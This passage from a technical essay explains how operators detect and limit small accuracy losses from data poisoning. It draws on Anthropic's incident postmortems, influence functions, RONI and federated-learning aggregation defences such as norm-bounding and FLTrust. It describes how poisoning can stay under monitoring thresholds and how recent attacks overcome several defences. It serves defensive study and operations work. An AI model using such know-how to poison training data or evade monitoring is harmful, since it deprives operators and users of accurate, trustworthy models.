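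Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test does better because it compares the model's accuracy in deployment with its accuracy before deployment. That helps only if poisoning had not already lowered the earlier accuracy. The provider in the handwriting example, whose model was poisoned from the start, would set μ at 80%, and its chart could run for years without a real alarm.

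## Deciding whether a decline is real and what caused it

A monitoring chart or a wave of complaints can alert an operator to a possible loss of accuracy, but it doesn't explain the loss. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published detailed accounts of two periods in which the quality of its service fell. Neither period involved poisoning, but the accounts show how an operator confirms and explains a small decline, and how long this can take even when there is a sound earlier version to return to.

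### Three faults in summer 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults. The first began on August 5, 2025, when 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers meant for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests to the model.

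Two more faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made a model skip the most likely next word because of a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip.

By late August, complaints were frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were too noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the servers.

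The first fault also had a small effect on average. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, average accuracy can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misdirected, it would have fallen by 1.6 points if one in ten of those requests failed as a result. But a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some people were affected much more than the average user. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misdirected.

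### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes that made Claude Code worse. In the first, on March 4, 2026, Anthropic deliberately reduced how much the models reasoned by default, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse but much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7. Some users may have noticed sooner because a message in the program had announced the change.

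On March 26, Anthropic released an update meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion recurred on every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repeated itself. The update had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

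The third change, on April 16, was an instruction telling the models to keep their answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the models' instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the three models that had received the instruction. (Anthropic does not specify whether this means three percentage points or 3% of the score.) When an operator runs many tests, one may show a drop by chance, but a similar drop in two models is harder to attribute to chance.

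| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | about 10 and 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Reasoning deleted repeatedly | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
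| Instruction to be brief | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The fix for the first fault took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service, 42 days after the fault began.

Users raised the alarm in both years, which seems to be common. In the talk *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021), head of machine-learning reliability at Google, said that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public is often first to notice an incident.

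### What carries over to poisoning

The same kinds of test could miss poisoning. The instruction to be brief caused a loss about as large as many of those from poisoning in published experiments, and weeks of testing did not detect it. In a poisoned service, as in Anthropic's, several small causes can also overlap and produce complaints that seem to have no pattern.

The main difference is that Anthropic had a good earlier version of everything it had changed. It could list its recent changes by date and reverse the suspicious ones, and if quality recovered, that also helped confirm the cause. An operator whose model has been poisoned has no entry for the poison in the list of changes, and may see only that the model was retrained on a certain day with thousands of new examples. If the poison was there from the first training, there is no clean release to restore.

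Anthropic's users could also compare the service with how they remembered it. But customers of the handwriting service in the earlier example have never seen it read 85% of characters correctly, so 80% would seem normal to them.

In one respect, poisoning is easier to detect than the compiler bug or the misrouting. A poisoned model has the same corrupted parameters wherever it runs, so the operator can measure the loss on any copy, given a suitable test and reference. With the compiler bug, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and requests went to the wrong servers only in live service.

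### The order of investigation

An operator should first run the cheapest checks and look for the most common causes. Collecting more labels costs less than retraining a model, and ordinary faults are much better documented than poisoning.

The first step is to repeat the measurement on new cases. In the earlier example, an operator tests 500 cases a week and gets an alarm when accuracy is below 82.4%. When a sound model with 85% accuracy sets off this alarm by chance, its measured accuracy averages about 81.7%, so a typical false alarm looks like a loss of more than three points. The sound model has only a 5% chance of setting off the alarm again on another 500 cases, but this second test would also miss a real fall to 82% about 40% of the time. With 2,000 new cases and a threshold that keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the test would miss that fall only about one time in forty.

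If the drop persists, the operator should run an old release and the new one on the same cases, using both archived and recent ones. Suppose the old release scored 85% on the archived cases when it was new. Three simple patterns of results point to different causes:

| Old release, archived cases | New release, archived cases | Old release, recent cases | New release, recent cases | Likely cause |
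|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 82% | 82% | Recent cases are harder or have worse labels |
| 85% | 82% | 85% | 82% | Something changed between the releases |
| 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | A fault in the serving software or the test |

In the last row, the old release now scores below its own recorded score. Its parameters have not changed, so new training data cannot be the cause. Anthropic's compiler bug caused this kind of decline. It apparently also affected Claude Opus 3, which was already more than a year old.

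The next possible causes to check are software and configuration. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience, and found that most were not specific to machine learning. According to *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), about 30% of those outages were inherent to machine learning, while 40% were inherent to distributed systems, in which many computers work together. Typical causes were poorly tested releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. These were outages in one company's pipeline, so the proportions may be different for small losses of accuracy.

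The operator should list every change made shortly before the decline began, including routine ones, and test the service with and without each one. The list should include deliberate trade-offs, such as compressing the model or shortening its reasoning, because the team that made the change may already have measured its effect on accuracy. AI models can help review the code. When Anthropic later gave its Opus 4.7 model the faulty March update and the related code, the model found the bug, though the older Opus 4.6 did not.

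A change in training software can also lower accuracy. To check for this, the operator can retrain on the old data with the new software. If accuracy falls to 82%, the software is the likely cause. If it stays at 85%, the new data is the more likely cause. The operator needs to train each version several times, because models trained on identical data can differ in accuracy by a percentage point or more.

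Before looking for a poisoner, the operator should also check for drift, which can affect the training data as well as the live inputs. For instance, a temporary surge in one kind of example can skew what the model learns. A respondent to a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, described such a case. A very common family of malware had distorted the training data, and the new model performed worse than the last one. The problem looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter.

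### Retraining without a suspect source

If the new data are still the most likely explanation, the operator can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different data source each time, and check whether accuracy recovers. The amount of retraining needed depends on how widely the poison is spread across sources.

Suppose a model has 20 sources of data, its accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and poison has lowered that accuracy by 1.5 points. If one source is responsible, it can be found with five runs without each source and five with all of them, or 105 runs in total. If ten sources each contribute 0.15 points of the loss, the formula for comparing training runs gives about 175 runs per version, or almost 3,700 in total. The test set must also be large enough that chance error does not hide a difference of 0.15 points.

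*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a more efficient approach, which works like a medical trial where the treatment is including a data source. The operator trains many models on random combinations of sources, then compares the models trained with a given source to those trained without it. Every model provides evidence about all 20 sources, so about 350 models could replace the 3,700 if the sources' effects add up, though that is still far too many for a large model.

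### Rejecting data that lower accuracy

RONI, the "reject on negative impact" method mentioned earlier, tests data before they enter the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) traces it to work by Nelson and colleagues in 2008. The original version has three steps:

1. Train a model on a small set of trusted data.
2. Add one suspect example and train again.
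3. Reject the example if the second model is significantly worse.

Testing every example in a set of 160,000 this way takes 160,000 extra training runs. Testing in batches saves time, but the operator then has to reject good examples along with bad ones.

Small effects are a bigger problem. If 8,000 poisoned examples together lower accuracy by 1.5 points, each accounts for about 0.0002 points on average, or a fiftieth of one answer on a test set of 10,000 cases. A single example has more influence on a model trained on a small trusted set, which is why RONI can work at all. But *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that RONI missed most of the poisoned examples that did little harm individually, although it is generally effective against untargeted poisoning. RONI worked best when the rejection threshold started high and was lowered as the data became cleaner, but the right thresholds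 were hard to choose.

Lower thresholds also reject more honest data. In a federated-learning experiment with handwritten digits, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) tested RONI (Reject on Negative Influence) with 10,000 validation images spread evenly across the digits, a mix the clients' data did not have. Every client except one honest one got a negative score in every round, so RONI would have rejected the other honest clients along with the poisoners.

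Rejecting good data can reduce accuracy more than the poison does. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested defences for models that predict numbers instead of classes. In some cases Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) did worse than no defence, and the paper reports an 18.11% increase in mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values.

RONI also depends on the trusted set. A larger set would make small effects easier to measure, but *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that an operator with enough trusted data could train on that data alone.

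### Tracing errors back to training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's answer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) divides the methods into three groups. The first retrains the model many times on different data, which takes too much computation to be practical even for moderately large models. The second uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. The third trains a separate model to predict how the original would behave with different training data, which also takes a lot of computation.

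The best-known gradient method is the influence function. It estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining:

change in error on a test case ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

Here n is the number of training examples, and g_test and g_train are the gradients for the test case and the training example. H describes how the training loss, the continuous measure of error that training reduces, curves around the model's current parameters. A negative result means that the model would do better on the test case without the training example. The formula is an approximation, and methods for large networks also approximate H⁻¹, because calculating it exactly is impractical.

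Investigators usually apply these methods to a wrong answer that an attack clearly caused. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), for example, starts from one misclassified input found after deployment. A small general loss of accuracy offers no such starting point. If accuracy falls from 85% to 82%, the model makes 18 errors in every hundred cases, of which 15 would have occurred anyway. An error picked at random has a one-in-six chance of being one of the three extra errors.

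An operator with a sound earlier release can compare it with the new one to choose better cases for tracing the cause of a decline. Suppose the new release is three points less accurate and the two differ in correctness on 5% of cases. Then only the old release is right on 4% of cases, and only the new one is right on 1%. Ordinary retraining might account for about 1% in each direction, so roughly three-quarters of the cases that only the old release got right would reflect the decline. Adding up each data source's estimated influence on several hundred of these cases could reveal a harmful supplier, though the estimates become less reliable when thousands of training examples each had a tiny effect.

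To use the federated tracing method, the operator must also have saved copies of the shared model and the clients' updates from selected rounds of training. Storing every update from 50 clients over 500 rounds takes about 100 gigabytes for a model with a million parameters, at four bytes each, and 100 terabytes for one with a billion. Saving only every tenth round cuts this to a tenth, but if a compromised client takes part in only one round in twenty, only two or three of the 50 saved rounds will include its updates.

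*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods relying on stored gradients do not work for code-completion models, because their developers do not keep the gradients. Tracing the cause is easier when a language model retrieves documents before answering, because investigators can check which ones it retrieved.

Even a successful search for the cause shows only that certain data lowered accuracy. A careless supplier and a malicious one can send the same wrong labels, so proving poisoning requires other evidence, such as an account's history or an employee's admission.

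### How often practitioners encounter poisoning

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, and about 17% said they had seen someone circumvent their AI systems. When participants explained in their own words what had happened, only two, or 1.4% of those surveyed, described poisoning. One gave a vague answer, and the other reported that a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data and harmed the models.

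Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, and this sample was not random because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities. Another nine participants gave no usable description of what they had seen, so there may have been more cases.

*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) gives a figure almost 20 times as high. Of 3,001 information-security workers in the United Kingdom and the United States, 26% said their organisation had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months, compared with 19% who reported ransomware. ISMS.online, which sells security-compliance software, commissioned the survey.

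The surveys were three years apart and used different questions and respondents, and companies used far more AI in 2025. Still, 26% is hard to accept as a measure of confirmed attacks. Ransomware victims receive a demand for money, while an organisation has to investigate to discover poisoning. Respondents choosing from types of incident may have counted suspicions or any bad data, whereas Grosse and colleagues could read a description and judge whether it was poisoning. Their figure, though small, is the better guide to recognised cases.

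Other surveys measure concern or exposure. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, and ten named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most. Of the 25 that answered a question about defences, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One interviewee called attacks on the organisation's models an "unknown unknown". In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that research often assumes poisoners can alter unrealistically large shares of the training data.

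Public databases of AI incidents probably miss small accuracy losses. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents. Most of the databases they reviewed rely on media articles instead of reports from the affected organisations, and journalists are unlikely to hear of a character recogniser that has lost three points of accuracy.

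A small accuracy loss might not qualify as an incident under the definition that Bieringer and colleagues propose, which requires harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property. They expect reporting to improve as laws such as the EU's AI Act make it mandatory, but the Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents, and organisations cannot report losses they have not noticed.

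### Why few reports fit two explanations

The number of reports depends on two quantities that nobody knows:

share of organisations reporting poisoning = share poisoned × share of those that recognise and report it

The number of reported poisonings does not show whether poisoning is rare or is common but usually goes unnoticed or unreported. If 1% of organisations have poisoned models and half of those recognise and report it, there will be five reports per thousand organisations. There will also be five if 10% have poisoned models and only one in twenty of those recognises and reports it.

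Other evidence supports each explanation. Poisoning a large service is expensive, and someone who controls 100,000 phones has more profitable uses for them, which suggests that attacks on such services are rare. But campaigns such as Poison Fountain show that some people are willing to try. Most of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed lacked suitable tools, so they might well have missed an attack. Organisations can miss other kinds of attack too. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports this uncertainty about AI-powered cyberattacks, including phishing.

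An operator can estimate how likely it is to notice a loss by staging one. A colleague could secretly replace the model in a test copy of the service with one that is 1.5 points less accurate, send the copy realistic traffic, and record whether and how quickly the monitoring team finds the loss. Repeating this with losses of different sizes would show which ones the team usually misses. If the team finds nearly all three-point losses within a month, years without an alarm are good evidence that no later poisoning has caused a lasting loss of that size, but they are very weak evidence if the team finds only one in ten.

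## Limiting losses that monitoring would miss

If a staged test shows that the monitoring team misses most one-point accuracy losses, the operator can instead limit how much any one contributor can change the model. This doesn't require knowing the unpoisoned accuracy, or whether anyone has poisoned the model. But some defences lower accuracy by more than the poisoning they prevent would, and an operator with no reference accuracy for comparison can't detect that loss either.

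### Limiting the size of updates

An update contains one number for each parameter, and its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. With norm-bounding, the server sets a maximum length τ and shrinks any longer update before averaging:

bounded update = update × min(1, τ / length of the update)

If the server limits each client's update to a maximum length of 10, it multiplies an update of length 40 by a quarter and leaves one of length 8 unchanged. In a round with 50 clients, a compromised client can then move the average by at most 10/50, or 0.2.

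The same reasoning covers a whole training run. If a share M of the clients is compromised, then over T rounds they can move the model by about

T × M × τ

even if they all push in the same direction every time. For 500 rounds and 0.01% of clients, that is 0.05τ, a twentieth of the furthest that a single round can move the model.

Norm-bounding limits how far the parameters move, but not how much accuracy falls. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe its theoretical robustness as "not established". *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) explains that norm-bounding relies on poisoned examples being very different from clean ones, and that it would not stop an attack whose updates looked ordinary.

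### Trimming extreme values

The trimmed mean handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values that the clients sent for that parameter, discards the m highest and the m lowest, and averages the remaining n − 2m. If five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0, the plain average is 1.96, while the trimmed mean with m = 1 is 0.23. A related rule takes the median, which is 0.2 here.

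The server has to choose m without knowing how many clients are malicious. If m is too low, some extreme values remain, and if it is too high, the server discards values from honest clients. A poisoner can also send values that are slightly wrong but within the normal range. These errors add up across parameters. According to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, the total error of any rule that works parameter by parameter grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger can have ten times the error.

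Trimming also takes more computation than norm-bounding because the server must sort the clients' values for every parameter. Multi-Krum, a rule that averages the updates closest to their neighbours, takes even more because it compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients.

### Capping the data from each contributor

Capping the number of training examples per client limits poisoners who corrupt data but don't alter updates. The table shows different caps applied to the handwriting experiment described earlier, in which 34 compromised clients each held 20,000 corrupted examples.

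| Cap on examples per client | Compromised clients' share of all examples |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 2,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call a cap on how much data each client contributes a highly effective defence against corrupted data. The server cannot see how much data a client holds, so the app on each device has to enforce the cap. An attacker who controls the device can ignore it, so the operator also needs a limit on updates. A company that trains its model in one place can apply the cap directly to each supplier, website or account. In either case, an attacker who can open many accounts can get around the cap.

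Capping each contributor's total share of the data may not be enough if one contributor supplies most of the examples of a class. In *Federated Art Chase*, ten clients trained a model to recognise sketches, and the malicious ones labelled their circles as doughnuts. Three malicious clients who held 64% of the circles lowered overall accuracy from 97.6% to 96.5%. In another run, five malicious clients who held only 21% of the circles had no measurable effect. An operator should therefore also cap each contributor's share of each class.

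### How well these limits work

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm-bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum on the same three datasets they had used without defences. With up to 0.1% of clients corrupting data or 0.01% altering updates, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Even with 1% of clients compromised, most losses stayed below one point. For norm-bounding, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the maximum length allowed for an update.

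They also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients altering updates, ten times the share they consider practical. Accuracy did not fall under the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, and it fell by less than five points under norm-bounding. By the formula above, the compromised clients in this test could move the model by up to 5τ, 100 times as far as in 500 rounds at the practical share. Compromised clients could eventually move the model that far in a service that keeps training for years, so norm-bounding does not rule out a loss of a few points.

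Where the defence does keep the loss below a point, the weekly monitoring described earlier would take months to find what remains.

Newer attacks do far more damage, but they were tested with far more malicious clients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. It tested plain averaging and eight defences, including norm-bounding, the trimmed mean and the median, on five datasets. The attack raised error rates by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse.

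The 2025 *SoK* benchmark also used large malicious shares. A separate test varied the share from 10% to 48% to measure its effect on the results. The table shows the average accuracy Zhang and colleagues measured under eight attacks that alter updates.

| Aggregation rule | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Norm-bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% |
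| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |

On the digits, the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. FLTrust, which uses a small trusted dataset, did best on both tasks.

These results don't contradict those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because fake clients made up a sixth of all clients in the 2024 attack instead of one in ten thousand. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) found that damage rose sharply once the compromised share passed 10% to 15%. An operator who can keep fake accounts out can probably rely on norm-bounding, but a small service with free registration cannot, since someone may be able to create 240 accounts in an afternoon.

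### The accuracy cost of a defence

A defence that discards or changes honest updates can make the model less accurate even when nobody is poisoning it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attack in two studies. The figures in brackets show how many points lower this is than with plain averaging in the same study.

| Aggregation rule | Shejwalkar and colleagues, 1,000 clients | *FLTrust*, 100 clients |
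|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | 84% |
| Norm-bounding | 86.6% (0) | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% (0) | 76% (8) |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% (0.4) | not tested |
| Median | 84.2% (2.4) | 75% (9) |
| FLTrust | not tested | 82% (2) |
| Certified ensemble | 74.2% (12.4) | not tested |
| Krum | 46.9% (39.7) | 46% (38) |

Krum reduces accuracy so much because it uses only one client's update in each round and discards the rest. The trimmed mean didn't reduce accuracy in one study but reduced it by eight points in the other. In *FLTrust*, the server discarded the 20 highest and 20 lowest of 100 values, which probably explains much of the difference. In the test with local differential privacy, where clients add noise to protect their data, the trimmed mean gave less than 55% accuracy in one case before any attack. An operator therefore can't assume that a defence will reduce accuracy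 on their service by the amount reported in a published table.

Suppose poisoning would lower accuracy by one point and the operator prevents this with the median rule. Because the rule itself lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, the service ends up 1.4 points less accurate than if the operator had done nothing. If the operator has used the rule from the start, they see 84.2% accuracy and may assume it is the best achievable, as the provider in the handwriting example did with 80%.

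The operator can measure a defence's net effect on accuracy by training the model with and without it on the same clients and testing both versions on the same trusted cases. The difference in accuracy is the loss from poisoning that the defence prevents minus the loss that the defence causes. If there is no poisoning, the difference reflects only the loss the defence causes.

### Certified defences

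*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The server trains many models, each on a small random group of clients, and the models vote on every answer. A few malicious clients can corrupt only the models whose groups include them.

If m of n clients are malicious and each group has k clients, the share of models with at least one malicious client is

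δ = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In the worst case, all of these models switch their votes from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner loses δ of the vote and the runner-up gains δ, so the answer cannot change if the winner's lead is more than 2δ.

With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, one malicious client can affect 1% of the models, so the guarantee covers any answer that leads by more than two percentage points. Twenty malicious clients can affect 18.4% of the models, which raises the required lead to more than 36.7 points. The guarantee then covers an answer that wins by 70% to 30% but not one that wins by 65% to 35%. With about 67 malicious clients, the required lead reaches 100 points and the guarantee covers no answer.

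Cao and colleagues used 500 such models to classify handwritten digits. With 20 of 1,000 clients malicious, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 88%, whatever those clients did. This guarantee rules out a collapse in accuracy but not a loss of a few points.

An operator can also apply the formula in reverse, to a voting model that may already be poisoned. If at most 20 clients were malicious, their attack could have changed only the answers that now have a lead of 36.7 points or less. The share of inputs with a lead in that range is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy loss, apart from a margin of error because the vote uses 500 models rather than one for every possible group of clients. The operator can calculate this limit without labels or a reference, which is rare among methods for judging a poisoned model.

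In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the voting model reached only 74.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a loss of 12 points, probably because each of its members learns from so few clients. Few operators would accept that certain loss to avoid a possible loss of about four points, which is what the researchers measured without a defence.

### A small trusted dataset as an anchor

In each round, FLTrust checks the clients' updates against the server's own clean examples in four steps:

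1. The server trains the current model on its own examples and gets a trusted update.
2. It compares the direction of each client's update with the trusted one. The trust score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of the trusted update.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In symbols, with g₀ as the trusted update, gᵢ as client i's update and sᵢ as its trust score,

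combined update = Σ sᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ / Σ sᵢ

A hundred trusted examples can be enough to limit these losses. On one version of the handwritten-digit task, *FLTrust* reports an error rate of 21% for a model trained only on the server's trusted examples and 5% for one that also used the clients' updates. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious, its method kept the error rate at or below 20%, while untargeted attacks raised it to 72% under the trimmed mean and 90% under plain averaging.

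FLTrust lowered accuracy by two points on CIFAR-10 and by zero or one point on the other five tasks. *Federated Art Chase* found no measurable loss from using it. With three of the ten clients malicious, FLTrust also removed the one-point loss caused by mislabelled circles. It never excluded a client completely, but it gave the malicious clients lower trust scores, which reduced their share of the total weight from 34% to 19%. When all ten were malicious, FLTrust made almost no difference, and accuracy fell to 88% with or without it.

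FLTrust works only if the trusted examples resemble the users' data reasonably well. Otherwise, the server gives low scores to honest clients. It was also one of the defences that the 2024 attack overcame, with error rising by at least 16 points on every dataset.

### Records of where data came from

An operator needs to know which examples came from a supplier to cap that supplier's contribution, leave it out of a retraining run or delete it later. A useful record lists the source of each batch of data, the date it arrived, who labelled it and which versions of the model trained on it. Keeping these records does not change the model, so it does not reduce accuracy.

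Records can also reveal problems in the test data. *Federated Art Chase* documents which images each experiment used and how the researchers selected them. The researchers reconstructed the selections and found that 3,990 of the 5,000 images in their main test set had been in the original model's training data. The test set was still suitable for comparing later versions, but not for fairly measuring accuracy on new sketches. The measured accuracy was a plausible 97.7%, so nobody could have detected the overlap from that figure.

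In federated learning, the server doesn't receive the training examples, so it can't record the source of each one, but it can log which clients took part in each round. A log of 500 rounds with 50 clients each has only 25,000 entries, though it reveals something about users and may need protection.

### A worked decision

Whether a defence is worth having depends on how likely poisoning is, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The illustrative figures below assume a service that makes 100 million predictions a year, where each error costs 10 cents to fix. Losing one percentage point of accuracy would then add a million errors a year, costing $100,000.

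Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone poisons the model, which would lower its accuracy by two points for the whole year if nobody acted. The expected damage is 100,000 errors, or $10,000. The example also assumes that:

- Norm-bounding, the median rule and FLTrust would each reduce the loss from two points to half a point, and each takes $3,000 of engineers' time a year.
- A trusted label costs 10 cents. The operator buys 1,000 for FLTrust, or 500 a week for monitoring.
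- Monitoring takes 5.4 weeks on average to detect the drop, as in the earlier example, and repairs take another four weeks. False alarms add about $1,100 a year.
- Trusted data, training runs and tests for a control model cost $10,000 a year and prevent half of the expected damage.

| Measure | Expected errors avoided | Errors added | Other costs | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounding, no accuracy cost | 75,000 | 0 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
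| Median, accuracy cost 2.4 points | 75,000 | 2,400,000 | $3,000 | −$235,500 |
| FLTrust, no accuracy cost | 75,000 | 0 | $3,100 | $4,400 |
| FLTrust, accuracy cost 1 point | 75,000 | 1,000,000 | $3,100 | −$95,600 |
| Weekly labels | 82,000 | 0 | $3,700 | $4,500 |
| Control model | 50,000 | 0 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |

Any accuracy lost to norm-bounding matters more than anything else in the table because the loss occurs every year, while poisoning happens in only one year out of 20. Norm-bounding stops being worthwhile if it lowers accuracy by more than 0.045 points. Detecting a loss that small would take about 1.9 million test cases, even if the models with and without the defence differed in correctness on only 5% of them. The equal scores of 86.6% in the CIFAR-10 comparison don't rule out a larger loss, because a test on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

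The operator can better judge whether norm-bounding reduces accuracy by counting how many updates the server shrinks. Norm-bounding changes only updates that exceed a maximum length, so if the maximum is high enough that honest clients almost never exceed it, the accuracy loss should be close to zero. A higher maximum also lets a poisoner change the model more, but still far less than plain averaging does.

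Norm-bounding reduces the expected damage from poisoning to $2,500 a year, which is less than the weekly labels cost. The labels can still be worth buying because they also reveal ordinary faults. If such a fault would lower accuracy by two points for a year, the labels are worth their cost when the chance of it occurring exceeds about 2.3% a year.

Whether these measures are worth their cost depends on the size of the service and the cost of an error. At a million predictions a year, the expected damage from poisoning is only $100, too little to justify any of them. If each error cost $10 instead of 10 cents, the same small service would face as much expected damage as the large one.
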